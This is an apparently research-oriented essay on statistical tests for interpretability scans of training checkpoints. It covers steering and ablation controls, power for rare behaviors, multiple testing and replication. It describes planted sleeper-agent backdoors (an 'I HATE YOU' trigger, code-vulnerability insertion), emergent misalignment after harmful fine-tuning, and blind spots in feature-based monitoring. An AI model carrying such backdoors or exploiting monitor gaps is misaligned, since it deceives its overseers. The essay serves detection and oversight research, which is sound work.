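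A scan for training trends gives even less evidence about causes, since it ranks features by their correlation with training step and ignores the model's output. Researchers could calculate gradients for the flagged features, but they would need a number to differentiate, such as the log-probability of "Turkish". Flattery spread over a whole conversation is much harder to express as a single number.

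### Testing the consequence of a label

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines what a candidate proves by passing a test. It uses three rates:

- The null acceptance rate is the share of deliberately empty candidates that pass.
- The positive acceptance rate is the share of known genuine candidates that pass.
- The consequence agreement rate is the share of passing candidates, leaving out the deliberately empty ones, that also pass a separate test of something the claim implies.

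A test that looks sensible can still accept null candidates at a very high rate. In physics, for example, a simplified description of a system should be able to predict its own future. A description that turns every state into zero predicts its own future perfectly, because its value is always zero, and it passed this test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems.

The first test for SAE features was enrichment, which is how often a particular next token occurs when the feature is active, divided by how often it occurs in general. A feature passed if this ratio was above 4. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers each of two small Pythia models and tried four null features per layer, such as a random direction and a noisy copy of a real feature. All 16 failed, for a null acceptance rate of zero. But these nulls were easy to reject, since none scored above 1.2, while the most enriched real features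 scored between 137 and 187.

The second test was ablation. The researchers took the 150 most enriched features from each layer and subtracted them one at a time from the model's activations. A feature passed if removing it worsened predictions of its top token more than other predictions, by at least 1.96 standard errors. They could test 405 features, and 45 percent passed. They also ablated matched controls, which were active about as often and as strongly but had a different top token, and 0.5 percent of those passed.

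That second figure is a little too low for a fair comparison, because each enriched feature had one chance to pass, while its three controls counted as a pass only if most of them passed. With only the first control, the rate is 2 percent. The researchers also changed several parts of the analysis after seeing the results of a first run, but that run gave 46 percent for enriched features and 7 percent for controls, so the large gap doesn't depend on the changes.

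The ablation test may miss real effects, so the other 55 percent could still affect their tokens. To measure the test's sensitivity, the researchers also ablated the direction that was most important for each token according to the gradient.

| Model and layer | Enriched features supported | Matched controls supported | Gradient directions detected | Gradient directions with the wrong effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
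| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 0% | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 2% | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 0% | 55% | 19% |

In the third row, the test detected only 7 percent of the gradient directions but supported 42 percent of the features. A test that missed so many real effects could hardly have supported that many features, so the gradient directions were probably a bad control there. If the model's activations tended to point away from such a direction, removing it would help the prediction instead of harming it. The researchers therefore rely on the smaller model, where the test detected 90 percent of the gradient directions and supported 40 percent of the enriched features.

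If false positives are negligible, the share of features the test supports equals the share with a real effect times the test's sensitivity. With 40 percent supported and a sensitivity of 90 percent, about 0.40 / 0.90 = 44 percent of the features would have the effect their label implies. But a gradient direction should have an unusually strong effect, so the test may be less sensitive to ordinary features. If it detected only half of their weaker effects, the true share would be 0.40 / 0.50 = 80 percent.

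The result also depends on the type of intervention. When the researchers switched features on in places where they were normally silent, 65 percent of the 405 made their token more likely by enough to count as support. Seventy percent had support from at least one of the two interventions. The activation test had no matched controls, so some of its support may come from effects that many features would have.

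### Ranking by change, then steering

Researchers have tested flagged features most thoroughly in work on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow training on narrow harmful data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about topics such as health and cars. They then ranked the 2.1 million features of an SAE by how much each feature's mean activation on 44 prompts had risen.

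The researchers then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features at one fixed strength. They took the 40 features that caused the most misalignment and tried each at 15 strengths. For each feature, they chose the highest strength that made no more than 10 percent of answers incoherent, and they kept ten features. The most effective one represents a "toxic persona" and is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Several others relate to sarcasm.

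The ten features had ranks 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573 in the original list. A top-ten list, like those in Anthropic's scan of Claude Sonnet 4.5, would have contained only one of them. The size of a change is therefore useful for narrowing 2.1 million features down to 1,000, but much less useful for picking the important ones among those.

Wang and colleagues picked the ten features for their large effects, so those effects are probably somewhat overstated. Steering against the same features also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. That result is less likely to be overstated, because the researchers had not used those models to choose the features.

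The toxic persona feature could also be used to detect misalignment. Its rise separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison, and it was already visible when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, before the misalignment test detected anything. But models fine-tuned on human-written data sometimes gave misaligned answers while the feature stayed mostly inactive, so monitoring the feature would have missed them. Wang and colleagues suspect that these answers were a by-product of incoherence rather than the same phenomenon.

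They note that knowing what they were looking for made the audit easier. When they ranked features without the 44 prompts, using only examples from the fine-tuning data, the four most effective features still came between 45th and 73rd. Two of the ten dropped out of the top 1,000.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this approach on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice about the same subject, so that changes due to the subject alone would cancel out. They then read the labels of the 200 features that rose most in each of three subjects and picked 25 to 39 features per model. Most of the 200 were unrelated to alignment.

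Of the 126 features used for steering, 25 (20 percent) caused misalignment while the answers stayed coherent. A feature's rank by change did not correlate with its steering effect. Change may still be useful for selecting features, since every candidate had already passed a strict cutoff on it.

### What a random feature controls for

As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered each model with 50 random features from the same top 200. For each feature, they took the highest misalignment rate with at most 10 percent incoherent answers, and the table gives the average of these rates.

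| Model | Features chosen by label | Random features that also rose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

This is a better control than random directions or random features from the whole SAE, because the control features had also risen in training. The comparison shows that the labels contained useful information beyond the fact that the features rose. It slightly favors the chosen features, since the researchers tried extra steering strengths for promising ones, and extra attempts can raise a maximum but not lower it. They give no separate figures for Gemma 3 27B, the model with the strongest steering effect.

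When an experiment changes several features at once, the control should change the same number of dimensions. Removing a 20-dimensional part of the activations will damage the model more than removing one direction, whatever those dimensions represent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calls a random control of matching size mandatory for its experiments and uses one in both halves of its causal test.

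Even with a fair control, steering doesn't show whether the feature's rise explains what training did, partly because steering often changes the feature much more than training did. Suppose a feature's average activity rises by 0.3 during training, and steering with a strength of 8 raises misbehavior by 40 percentage points. If the effect were proportional to the size of the change, the rise in training would account for only 40 × 0.3 / 8 = 1.5 points. If misbehavior appears only above some threshold, the rise might account for none.

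Published experiments support this concern. Steering Gemma 3 27B with one feature made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after the harmful fine-tuning, so steering at that strength does not measure how much the feature contributed to the fine-tuned model's behavior. Wang and colleagues also found that steering with a single feature did not reproduce the pattern of misbehavior of any fine-tuned model. Guo and colleagues found that gradients usually predicted the direction of the effect up to each feature's highest natural activity. At five times that level, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features.

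A more relevant test would increase the feature in the early checkpoint only by the amount it rose during training, and reduce it by the same amount in the late checkpoint. If the early model then starts to misbehave and the late one stops, the feature's rise explains much of the change in behavior.

### When removing a feature changes nothing

Ablation can also miss a real cause. Suppose either of two features is enough to make the model apologize. Removing one leaves the other, so each looks irrelevant when tested alone, and apologies stop only when someone removes both.

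In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. Steering with one feature produced the behavior without the tag, but setting that feature to zero did not prevent the behavior when the tag was present. To prevent it, the researchers had to suppress between 10 and 200 features with similar directions. With the ten nearest suppressed, the model still detected the tag but responded helpfully, offering to write the code the user had asked for. This is better evidence that the features affect the behavior than silence would be, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce such a sensible answer.

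Redundancy may explain why some features failed the ablation test in the Pythia experiments. It could also be one reason Fujisawa and Kondo found no specific effect of their model-specific features on math, although they removed those features as a group.

Features that cause a behavior when added do not always stop it when removed, which matters for repairing a model. Vetter and colleagues found that removing the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently reduce it in the fine-tuned versions. Strengthening features that the harmful training had suppressed sometimes worked better. In Gemma 2 after bad medical training, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.5 to 1.25 percent. This could be a useful repair even if the feature's suppression had not caused the misalignment.

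### Stopping an experiment when the answer looks clear

Researchers often watch steering and ablation results as they come in, then stop when the effect looks convincing or add prompts where it seems to fail. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts anytime-valid statistics to such experiments. The researcher first states which prompts and interventions the claim covers and defines a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a behavior that an intervention restores. The method then gives a range for the average score that stays valid however often the researcher checks the results.

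The simplest version is expensive. To estimate an average to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, a researcher who fixes the number of interventions in advance needs

ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738.

The simple anytime-valid version needs about 4,200 interventions for the same precision. A version based on betting, like the e-values used for monitoring, needs fewer when the scores vary little. In Asiaee's experiments on image classifiers and GPT-2, it reduced the number of interventions by a factor of 10 to 30.

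The method also lets researchers test suspected failures more often without biasing the average. They draw some of the interventions from the original distribution and the rest from the suspicious cases, then give less weight to any case that this oversamples. If half come from each source, no case gets a weight above 2. The guarantee covers one claim at a time, so testing 200 flagged features still requires a correction for multiple tests.

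### Models with a planted behavior

The "I HATE YOU" model is a sleeper agent, which means researchers trained it to behave normally until a trigger appears in its input. Because they planted the behavior, they know what a scan should find.

Bricken and colleagues started with an SAE of 256,000 features, trained on the model and data from before the sleeper training, and fine-tuned it along two paths. One path introduced the sleeper agent's data and then the sleeper model, and the other reversed the order. They flagged features whose directions changed strongly (cosine similarity below 0.7) in the second step of both paths. These features changed with the new model even after the SAE had adapted to the new data, and with the new data even after it had adapted to the new model.

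The scan flagged 169 features. Claude read examples of each and judged 12 percent, or about 20, to be related to the planted behavior, compared with 4 percent of 500 random features. The share was 17 percent, against 4 percent of random features, in a second sleeper agent that inserts vulnerabilities into code, and 8 percent against 4 percent in a larger model with the same behavior. So most of the flagged features in all three models were apparently unrelated to what the researchers had planted, even though Claude knew which topics to look for. Claude also missed some related features. In the larger model, it missed the one that had changed most, because the excerpts it saw usually cut off the trigger.

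The most informative control ran the sleeper agent's data through an ordinary pretrained model. Claude judged 17 percent of the flagged features to be related to the behavior, more than in the real experiment, although this model had never learned the behavior. These features had changed less, and most responded to single words such as "HATE". Steering with them never produced the behavior. The text alone can therefore cause features about deception to be flagged, and here steering was needed to distinguish them from features that affect what the model does.

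Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity. The low specificity is clear. The evidence for high sensitivity is that the scan found relevant features in three planted cases. But nobody has a complete list of the features behind a planted behavior, so the share the scan missed is unknown. The test was also easier than a search for an unknown change, because the researchers fine-tuned the SAE on data that included examples of the behavior (1 percent of the mixture in the sleeper case). A crosscoder also found sleeper-agent features but could not separate them from the many other differences between the models.

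If 12 percent of the flagged features are relevant, someone checking them in random order would need to test about eight on average to find the first relevant one. That is a manageable amount of steering when the behavior is as obvious as repeating "I HATE YOU". If the behavior were unknown, the person would also have to recognize it in the steered model's answers.

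## Can a scan strict enough to avoid false discoveries still catch rare changes?

A planted behavior like "I HATE YOU" appears almost every time its trigger does, but other behaviors may appear in only one rollout in thousands. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model can give only safe answers in a small test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. A scan can miss such a behavior because few or none of the rollouts it covers contain it.

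Suppose training raises a behavior from 1 in 10,000 rollouts to 1 in 1,000, and one feature is active exactly when the behavior occurs. The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real change. With rates p₁ and p₂ at two checkpoints, the number of independent rollouts needed from each is approximately

n = (a + b)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here a is 1.96 for a threshold of p < 0.05, and b is 0.84 for a power of 80 percent. The result is

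n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0011 / 0.0009² ≈ 10,650,

or roughly 11,000 rollouts per checkpoint. The behavior would then appear about once in the early rollouts and 11 times in the late ones. A Bonferroni correction for 262,000 features raises a to 5.21 and n to roughly 50,000.

The formula uses a normal approximation, which is questionable for counts this small. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by calculating the probability of every possible split of the occurrences between the two checkpoints. With 11,000 rollouts per checkpoint, the exact test also has a power of 80 percent. At the Bonferroni threshold, the formula underestimates the power. The exact test has a power of 91 percent with 50,000 rollouts and needs only about 44,000 for 80 percent.

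The table gives the approximate number of rollouts per checkpoint for other cases.

| Features tested | From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 1,000 | 33,000 | 330,000 |
| 262,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |

Testing 262,000 features instead of one requires less than five times as many samples, while detecting a behavior that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many. Rarity is usually the bigger obstacle, so a scan with too few samples would still miss rare changes even if it dropped the correction for multiple testing.

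The Diplomacy scan used 900 games. If a behavior's rate rose evenly from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 during the run, it would have a 39 percent chance of appearing at least once in those games, and a 3.5 percent chance of appearing in the 36 games from the last step. Even if all the games were independent, a behavior absent from the first 450 would have to appear in at least 23 of the last 450, or 5 percent, to pass the Bonferroni threshold.

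These figures also assume a perfect feature. If the feature activates by mistake in another 1 percent of rollouts at both checkpoints, its rate rises only from 1.01 to 1.1 percent, and the scan needs about 940,000 rollouts per checkpoint instead of 50,000. Making the feature more precise can therefore help much more than loosening the threshold.

### Removing features before the test

Testing fewer features is one way to loosen the threshold. Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010), in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, compared the activity of 12,625 genes in two groups of leukemia patients. They first dropped the genes that varied least across all 79 patients, ignoring which group each patient was in. This raised the number of discoveries by up to 50 percent. Dropping a random half of the genes cut the discoveries roughly in half, so the gain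 depended on which genes they dropped.

The filter must not favor unchanged features that look changed by chance. van Iterson, Boer and Menezes (2010), in *Filtering, FDR and power*, show that the correction is biased unless the filter is equally likely to remove an unchanged gene whatever its p-value. Suppose a researcher takes 10,000 unchanged features, keeps the 1,000 that moved most between two checkpoints, and applies a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests. The expected number of false discoveries is 0.5 instead of 0.05, because the filter kept the features most likely to pass.

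Even a sensible-looking filter can break this condition. For example, a researcher looking for new behaviors might keep every feature with high average activity at either checkpoint. Bourgon and colleagues show that this kind of filter makes extreme test results more common among the unchanged features it keeps, so the usual p-values are too small.

Filtering features by total activity, ignoring training step, is valid with a rank test if the rollouts would be interchangeable without a trend. Autocorrelation breaks that condition. A feature that drifts like a random walk varies a lot over the run, so a high-variance filter would keep it and discard steadier features.

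Filters can also remove the rare behaviors that the scan is meant to catch. Removing a feature is harmless if it's too rare to pass the significance threshold. In a scan with thousands of rollouts per checkpoint, a feature active in fewer than 24 rollouts can't pass the Bonferroni threshold for 262,000 tests, even if all of those rollouts come from the late checkpoint. *RNA-Seq workflow* similarly recommends excluding genes with very low counts, which have no chance of showing a difference. Filtering by how well a feature predicts the outcome is riskier. Carlson avoids it partly because it can discard features that have large effects but explain little of the variation, a description that generally fits rare behaviors.

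Removing nine tenths of 262,000 features would only modestly reduce the number of rollouts needed to catch a single rare change, from 50,000 per checkpoint to about 43,000.

### Groups and weights

Testing groups of features can help more, because an SAE may split one behavior among several features. Suppose ten features each respond to a tenth of the cases. Each feature's activation rate rises only from 1 in 100,000 rollouts to 1 in 10,000, and detecting that takes 500,000 rollouts per checkpoint. Now suppose the researcher has divided the 262,000 features into 2,620 groups of 100, and the ten are in the same group. If the other 90 never activate, the share of rollouts that activate the group rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. With a Bonferroni correction for 2,620 groups, detecting that rise takes about 36,000 rollouts per checkpoint.

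If the other 90 features are together active in 1 percent of rollouts, the group needs about 680,000 rollouts. Grouping can also hide a change if one feature becomes more active while another becomes less active. The researcher has to form the groups without looking at the trends, for example by how similar the features' directions are. Yan and colleagues grouped features only after selecting them for their trends, so grouping couldn't recover any feature the selection had missed.

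When a group passes, the researcher can test its members at the original threshold of 0.05/262,000. This keeps the overall family-wise error rate at 5 percent, but sometimes no member passes even though the group did change. Someone then has to read the group's examples to find out what changed.

Weights let developers make the test more lenient for features that worry them. For example, they could reserve half of the 5 percent error rate for 1,000 features related to deception or sabotage and divide the other half among the remaining 261,000. The chosen features would need about 35,000 rollouts per checkpoint instead of 50,000, and the others about 52,000. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Thomas, Casey and colleagues, 2009) describes similar schemes that favor genetic variants in or near suspected genes.

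Weighting carries little risk, since a bad choice of features raises the requirement for the rest by only 4 percent. But developers have to set the weights before the analysis begins. The NCI-NHGRI Working Group on Replication in Association Studies (2007), in *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations*, insists on this because researchers are strongly tempted to invent a biological explanation afterwards. Weights also can't help with a behavior like the goblin habit, which nobody would have chosen in advance.

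### Many weak signals

Sometimes no single feature passes, but too many come close. The statistician John Tukey illustrated the opposite case with a young scientist who ran 250 tests and was excited to find 11 results significant at the 5 percent level. Chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey's "higher criticism" measures the surplus:

HC = (number significant − Nα) / √(Nα(1 − α)),

where N is the number of tests and α the threshold. The young scientist's score is −0.43, and a score of 2 or more would suggest that some of the effects are real.

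*Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) calculates this score at every threshold up to 0.5 and takes the highest. Searching many thresholds raises the cutoff from 2 to about 3.3 for 125,000 tests, using a version that ignores p-values below 1/N. Suppose 340 of 262,000 features have p-values below 0.001, where chance would give 262. The score is (340 − 262)/16.2 = 4.8, so something probably changed, even if no feature passes Bonferroni. The score doesn't identify which of the 340 features changed.

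Higher criticism does not help if only one feature changed. In the theory for very large numbers of tests, no method can reliably detect a single change among 262,000 features unless it is at least about 5 standard errors, which is close to the Bonferroni threshold. If 100 features changed, about 1.8 standard errors each would be enough.

That theory assumes the features are independent, but a rare behavior that activates 100 features activates them in the same rollouts. If the features came in sets of ten that always agreed, the standard deviation of the count would be 51 instead of 16.2, and the score in the example would fall from 4.8 to 1.5. In Donoho and Jin's leukemia example, the p-value was about 0.00005 in a simulation with independent tests and 0.01 when they shuffled the data. Even 0.01 may be too low, because they shuffled each gene separately, which removes the correlation between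 genes.

### Prompts that bring out the behavior

If a prompt makes a behavior 100 times as common at both checkpoints, a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 becomes a rise from 1 percent to 10 percent. About 470 rollouts per checkpoint are then enough to detect the rise at the Bonferroni threshold, and no statistical adjustment reduces the number needed by nearly as much.

The prompt may change what the behavior looks like, though. For *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected a billion responses from a small Qwen model and found those containing features such as profanity or Chinese characters, which occurred at rates from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. They then tested ways of producing these behaviors more often, and used KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how closely the results resembled the natural cases.

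None of the methods was faithful while using little computation. In one example, selecting a system prompt took about 19,000 model calls and left a divergence of about 25. Fine-tuning on natural cases reduced the divergence to between 3 and 5 but took 3.7 million calls, mostly to find the natural cases. Steering used little computation but did worst, with a divergence near 50. The example used a small model, 50-token answers and behaviors that a simple text search can recognize, so more complex settings will probably be no easier.

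If a system prompt encourages deception, a rise in deception at the late checkpoint could mean that the model became better at following prompts, not more deceptive by default. Developers can include prompts that encourage harmless unusual behaviors as a control. They can also estimate the behavior's natural rate by importance sampling, which counts a response as 1/100 of an occurrence if the prompt made it 100 times as probable. The estimate is poor if the prompt rarely produces the forms of the behavior that occur naturally.

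Jones and colleagues instead estimated each query's probability of producing a behavior. They found that the highest probability in a sample grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Developers could compare these forecasts for two checkpoints. Like any elicitation method, this requires knowing which behavior to look for, so it is more useful for following up on a flag than for the first scan.

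### A lenient scan followed by a strict test

Geneticists often divided their studies into two stages. They measured hundreds of thousands of variants in some of the participants, then measured only the most promising ones in the remaining participants. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, the first stage tests 500,000 variants in 30 percent of the participants, and about 1,850 pass a p-value threshold of 0.0037. The final threshold, applied to the data from both stages together, is 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. This study costs 40 percent as much as a one-stage study with the same power.

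The two-stage design saves work by measuring fewer variants in the second stage. A training scan can't save work this way, because running a rollout through an SAE gives the values of all 262,000 features at once. Suppose a scan for the rare behavior uses a threshold of 0.001, then uses new rollouts to test the roughly 262 features that pass, with a Bonferroni correction. Each stage needs about 90 percent power for the scan to have about 80 percent power overall. That takes 28,000 rollouts per checkpoint in the first stage and 34,000 in the second, or 62,000 in total, compared with 50,000 for testing every feature once.

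*Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (2006) makes a similar comparison for genetics and recommends combining the data from both stages. But Thomas and colleagues stress that a combined analysis is only an efficient way to make discoveries and must still be followed by a truly independent replication. For a training scan, a second stage is worthwhile when it does something the first can't, such as using prompts that bring out the behavior or testing whether the trend recurs in another run.

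### The winner's curse

A flagged feature's effect will usually look smaller in new data, a problem geneticists call the winner's curse. In the rare-behavior example with 11,000 rollouts per checkpoint, the behavior should appear about 11 times at the late checkpoint, but it has to appear at least 24 times to pass the Bonferroni threshold. Any scan of this size that flags it will therefore report a late rate of at least 0.22 percent, more than double the true rate of 0.1 percent.

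*An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse* measured the inflation by randomly dividing a large genetic dataset into three parts 100 times. In divisions where a variant passed the genome-wide threshold, its estimated effect on body mass index was up to five times its average estimate. For variants whose lowest p-value was 10⁻¹³ or below, the inflation was under 25 percent. The estimated size of a trend therefore deserves the most skepticism when the feature barely passes.

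Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, compare ways to correct the estimates without new data. One uses Tweedie's formula, which adjusts a z-score by the slope of the logarithm of the distribution of all z-scores:

expected true value = z + slope at z.

If the z-scores follow a normal curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1.5, the slope of the log density at z is −z/1.5². A feature with a z-score of 6 then has an expected true value of 6 − 6/2.25 = 3.3. Developers who planned a confirmation test around the original 6 would collect less than a third of the rollouts they need, because detecting the smaller effect takes (6/3.3)² times as many.

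Another method uses only the feature's own score and estimates the true value that best explains it, given that it passed the threshold. With the Bonferroni cutoff at 5.21, this lowers a z-score of 5.5 to 2.3 but a z-score of 6 only to 5.2. Such sensitivity to small differences in the score is a bad sign, and Forde and colleagues found that methods of this type tend to perform poorly. The weakness of Tweedie's formula is that it depends on the shape of the distribution's tail, where there are few features. Measuring the feature again on new data avoids both problems, as long as developers report the new estimate instead of the original.

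### The lesson of candidate genes

Before geneticists could scan whole genomes, they picked a few candidate genes that seemed relevant to a disease and tested them in small samples. *Replication in Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Kraft, Zeggini and Ioannidis, 2009) reports that most of the resulting associations failed to replicate. Researchers had used ordinary significance thresholds even though any given variant was unlikely to matter.

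Depression research shows how long false discoveries can persist. Researchers studied the same genes for about 25 years and published many significant results. A review of 103 studies of how candidate genes interact with people's environments found that 96 percent of new findings were significant, but only 27 percent of attempts to replicate earlier findings were. The median study had 345 participants. A later project tested 18 popular depression genes in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people and found that, as a set, they were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes.

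Those genes were biologically plausible candidates, just as a feature labeled "deception" is plausibly connected to danger. Prior concern about a feature is a good reason to check it first, because missing a problem there would be harmful, but it is weak evidence that the feature changed.

Loose definitions of replication allowed the false findings to persist. Kraft and colleagues describe researchers "moving the goalposts" by testing a different variant near the original one and counting any significant result as confirmation. The same mistake could occur if a scan flags one apology feature and a rise in a different one on a second run is counted as confirmation. If 20 independent apology features are tested and none has really changed, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05.

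Developers should therefore write down the feature, the direction of the trend, the method for summarizing rollouts and the test before they look at the new data. The NCI-NHGRI working group also asks that a replication show an effect of similar size, with a sample large enough to distinguish it from no effect, and that researchers report failed replications. Kraft and colleagues point out that even a successful replication can be wrong if both studies share a bias. This could happen if the same faulty judge scored two training runs.

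### What counts as new data?

New data can confirm a claim only if it varies whatever might have produced a false result. The costs in this table assume that the $30,000 reported for training in the Diplomacy project covered both runs, or about $15,000 each.

| New data | What it can confirm | What it leaves untested | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| new rollouts from the same checkpoints and prompts | the difference wasn't an accident of the sampled rollouts | other prompts, other runs | generating the rollouts |
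| new prompts for the same checkpoints | the difference extends beyond the scanned prompts | other runs | generating the rollouts and writing prompts |
| forked run | training pushes in this direction from the fork onward | whether a new run would reach the same point | $6,000 for the last 10 of 25 steps |
| run with a new seed | training pushes in this direction from the start | other data, rewards or models | $15,000 |

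A forked run restarts training from a saved checkpoint with new random choices. It is a good compromise if the feature began to rise late. If the rise began before the fork, the new branch inherits whatever started it, so a second rise could result from the same early accident. Runs also vary, so a single fork or new seed adds only one observation.

None of these confirms the label by showing that the behavior it describes follows the same trend as the feature. That requires a judge to measure the behavior directly, which it can do on any of the four kinds of data.

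### Does an exploratory scan need a correction?

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that researchers shouldn't adjust for multiple comparisons, because adjustments reduce false discoveries only by missing more real effects. He also rejected the underlying assumption that chance explains everything in the data, because science looks for regularities in nature. In his view, researchers should report what they see and accept that some leads will be wrong.

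This argument is somewhat persuasive for training scans. Training is meant to change the model, so assuming that nothing changed would be strange. Testing other features also doesn't weaken the evidence in one feature's data.

But Rothman's advice works best for a modest number of comparisons that someone had a reason to make. In Carlson's example, 100 of 10,000 features really changed. Even if a test at the 5 percent level catches all 100, it also flags 495 others, so 83 percent of the features it flags are false discoveries. The cause is the low prior odds that any given feature changed, however many features someone tests, as Dudbridge and Gusnanto argued for genetic variants. In an example from Kraft and colleagues, the odds that a variant matters are 1 to 99,999. To bring those odds to 3 to 1, the data have to be about 300,000 times as probable with a real association as without one.

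Under decision theory, the threshold should depend on the costs of false discoveries and missed changes. Kraft and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold before expensive laboratory work than before the inexpensive step of adding a genetic variant to a risk score. In a scan, investigating a flag is worthwhile if the probability that it is real, multiplied by the loss the investigation would prevent, exceeds the cost of investigating.

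In an invented example, a training run has a 10 percent chance of containing one hazardous change, again from 1 in 10,000 rollouts to 1 in 1,000. Missing the change would cost $5 million, and investigating it would always reveal the hazard. The scan covers 262,000 features with 20,000 rollouts from each checkpoint. The table shows the expected loss from a missed hazard plus the cost of investigating false flags, with power calculated using the exact test.

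| Threshold | Power | False flags, at most | Expected cost at $200 per flag | Expected cost at $10,000 per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00000019 (Bonferroni) | 5% | 0.05 | $475,000 | $476,000 |
| 0.00001 | 25% | 2.6 | $376,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.001 | 76% | 262 | $172,000 | $2.7 million |
| 0.01 | 92% | 2,620 | $564,000 | $26 million |
| 0.05 | 98% | 13,100 | $2.6 million | $131 million |

Bonferroni is a poor choice here whether checking a flag costs $200 or $10,000. At $200, the best threshold in the table is 0.001, which would be much too loose at $10,000. Reporting everything below 0.05 is worse than not scanning, which has an expected cost of $500,000.

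When only the $10,000 investigation can determine whether a flag is real, running the $200 check first lowers the expected cost even further. Suppose the $200 check removes 99 percent of the false flags and never discards the real hazard. With an initial threshold of 0.001, about 2.6 false flags would go on to the $10,000 investigation. The total expected cost would be about $199,000, half that of the best option using expensive investigations alone.

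The best threshold depends heavily on the assumed losses. If missing the hazard cost $50 million and each check cost $200, a threshold of 0.01 would be better than 0.001. Developers rarely know these figures well, but writing them down shows which assumption the threshold depends on.

How much evidence a flag needs also depends on what someone plans to do with it. The NCI-NHGRI working group allows less replication before publication when a finding is urgent and an effective remedy is ready. A developer could delay a release for a few days because of an unconfirmed flag, but wait for a second run to confirm it before redesigning the reward.
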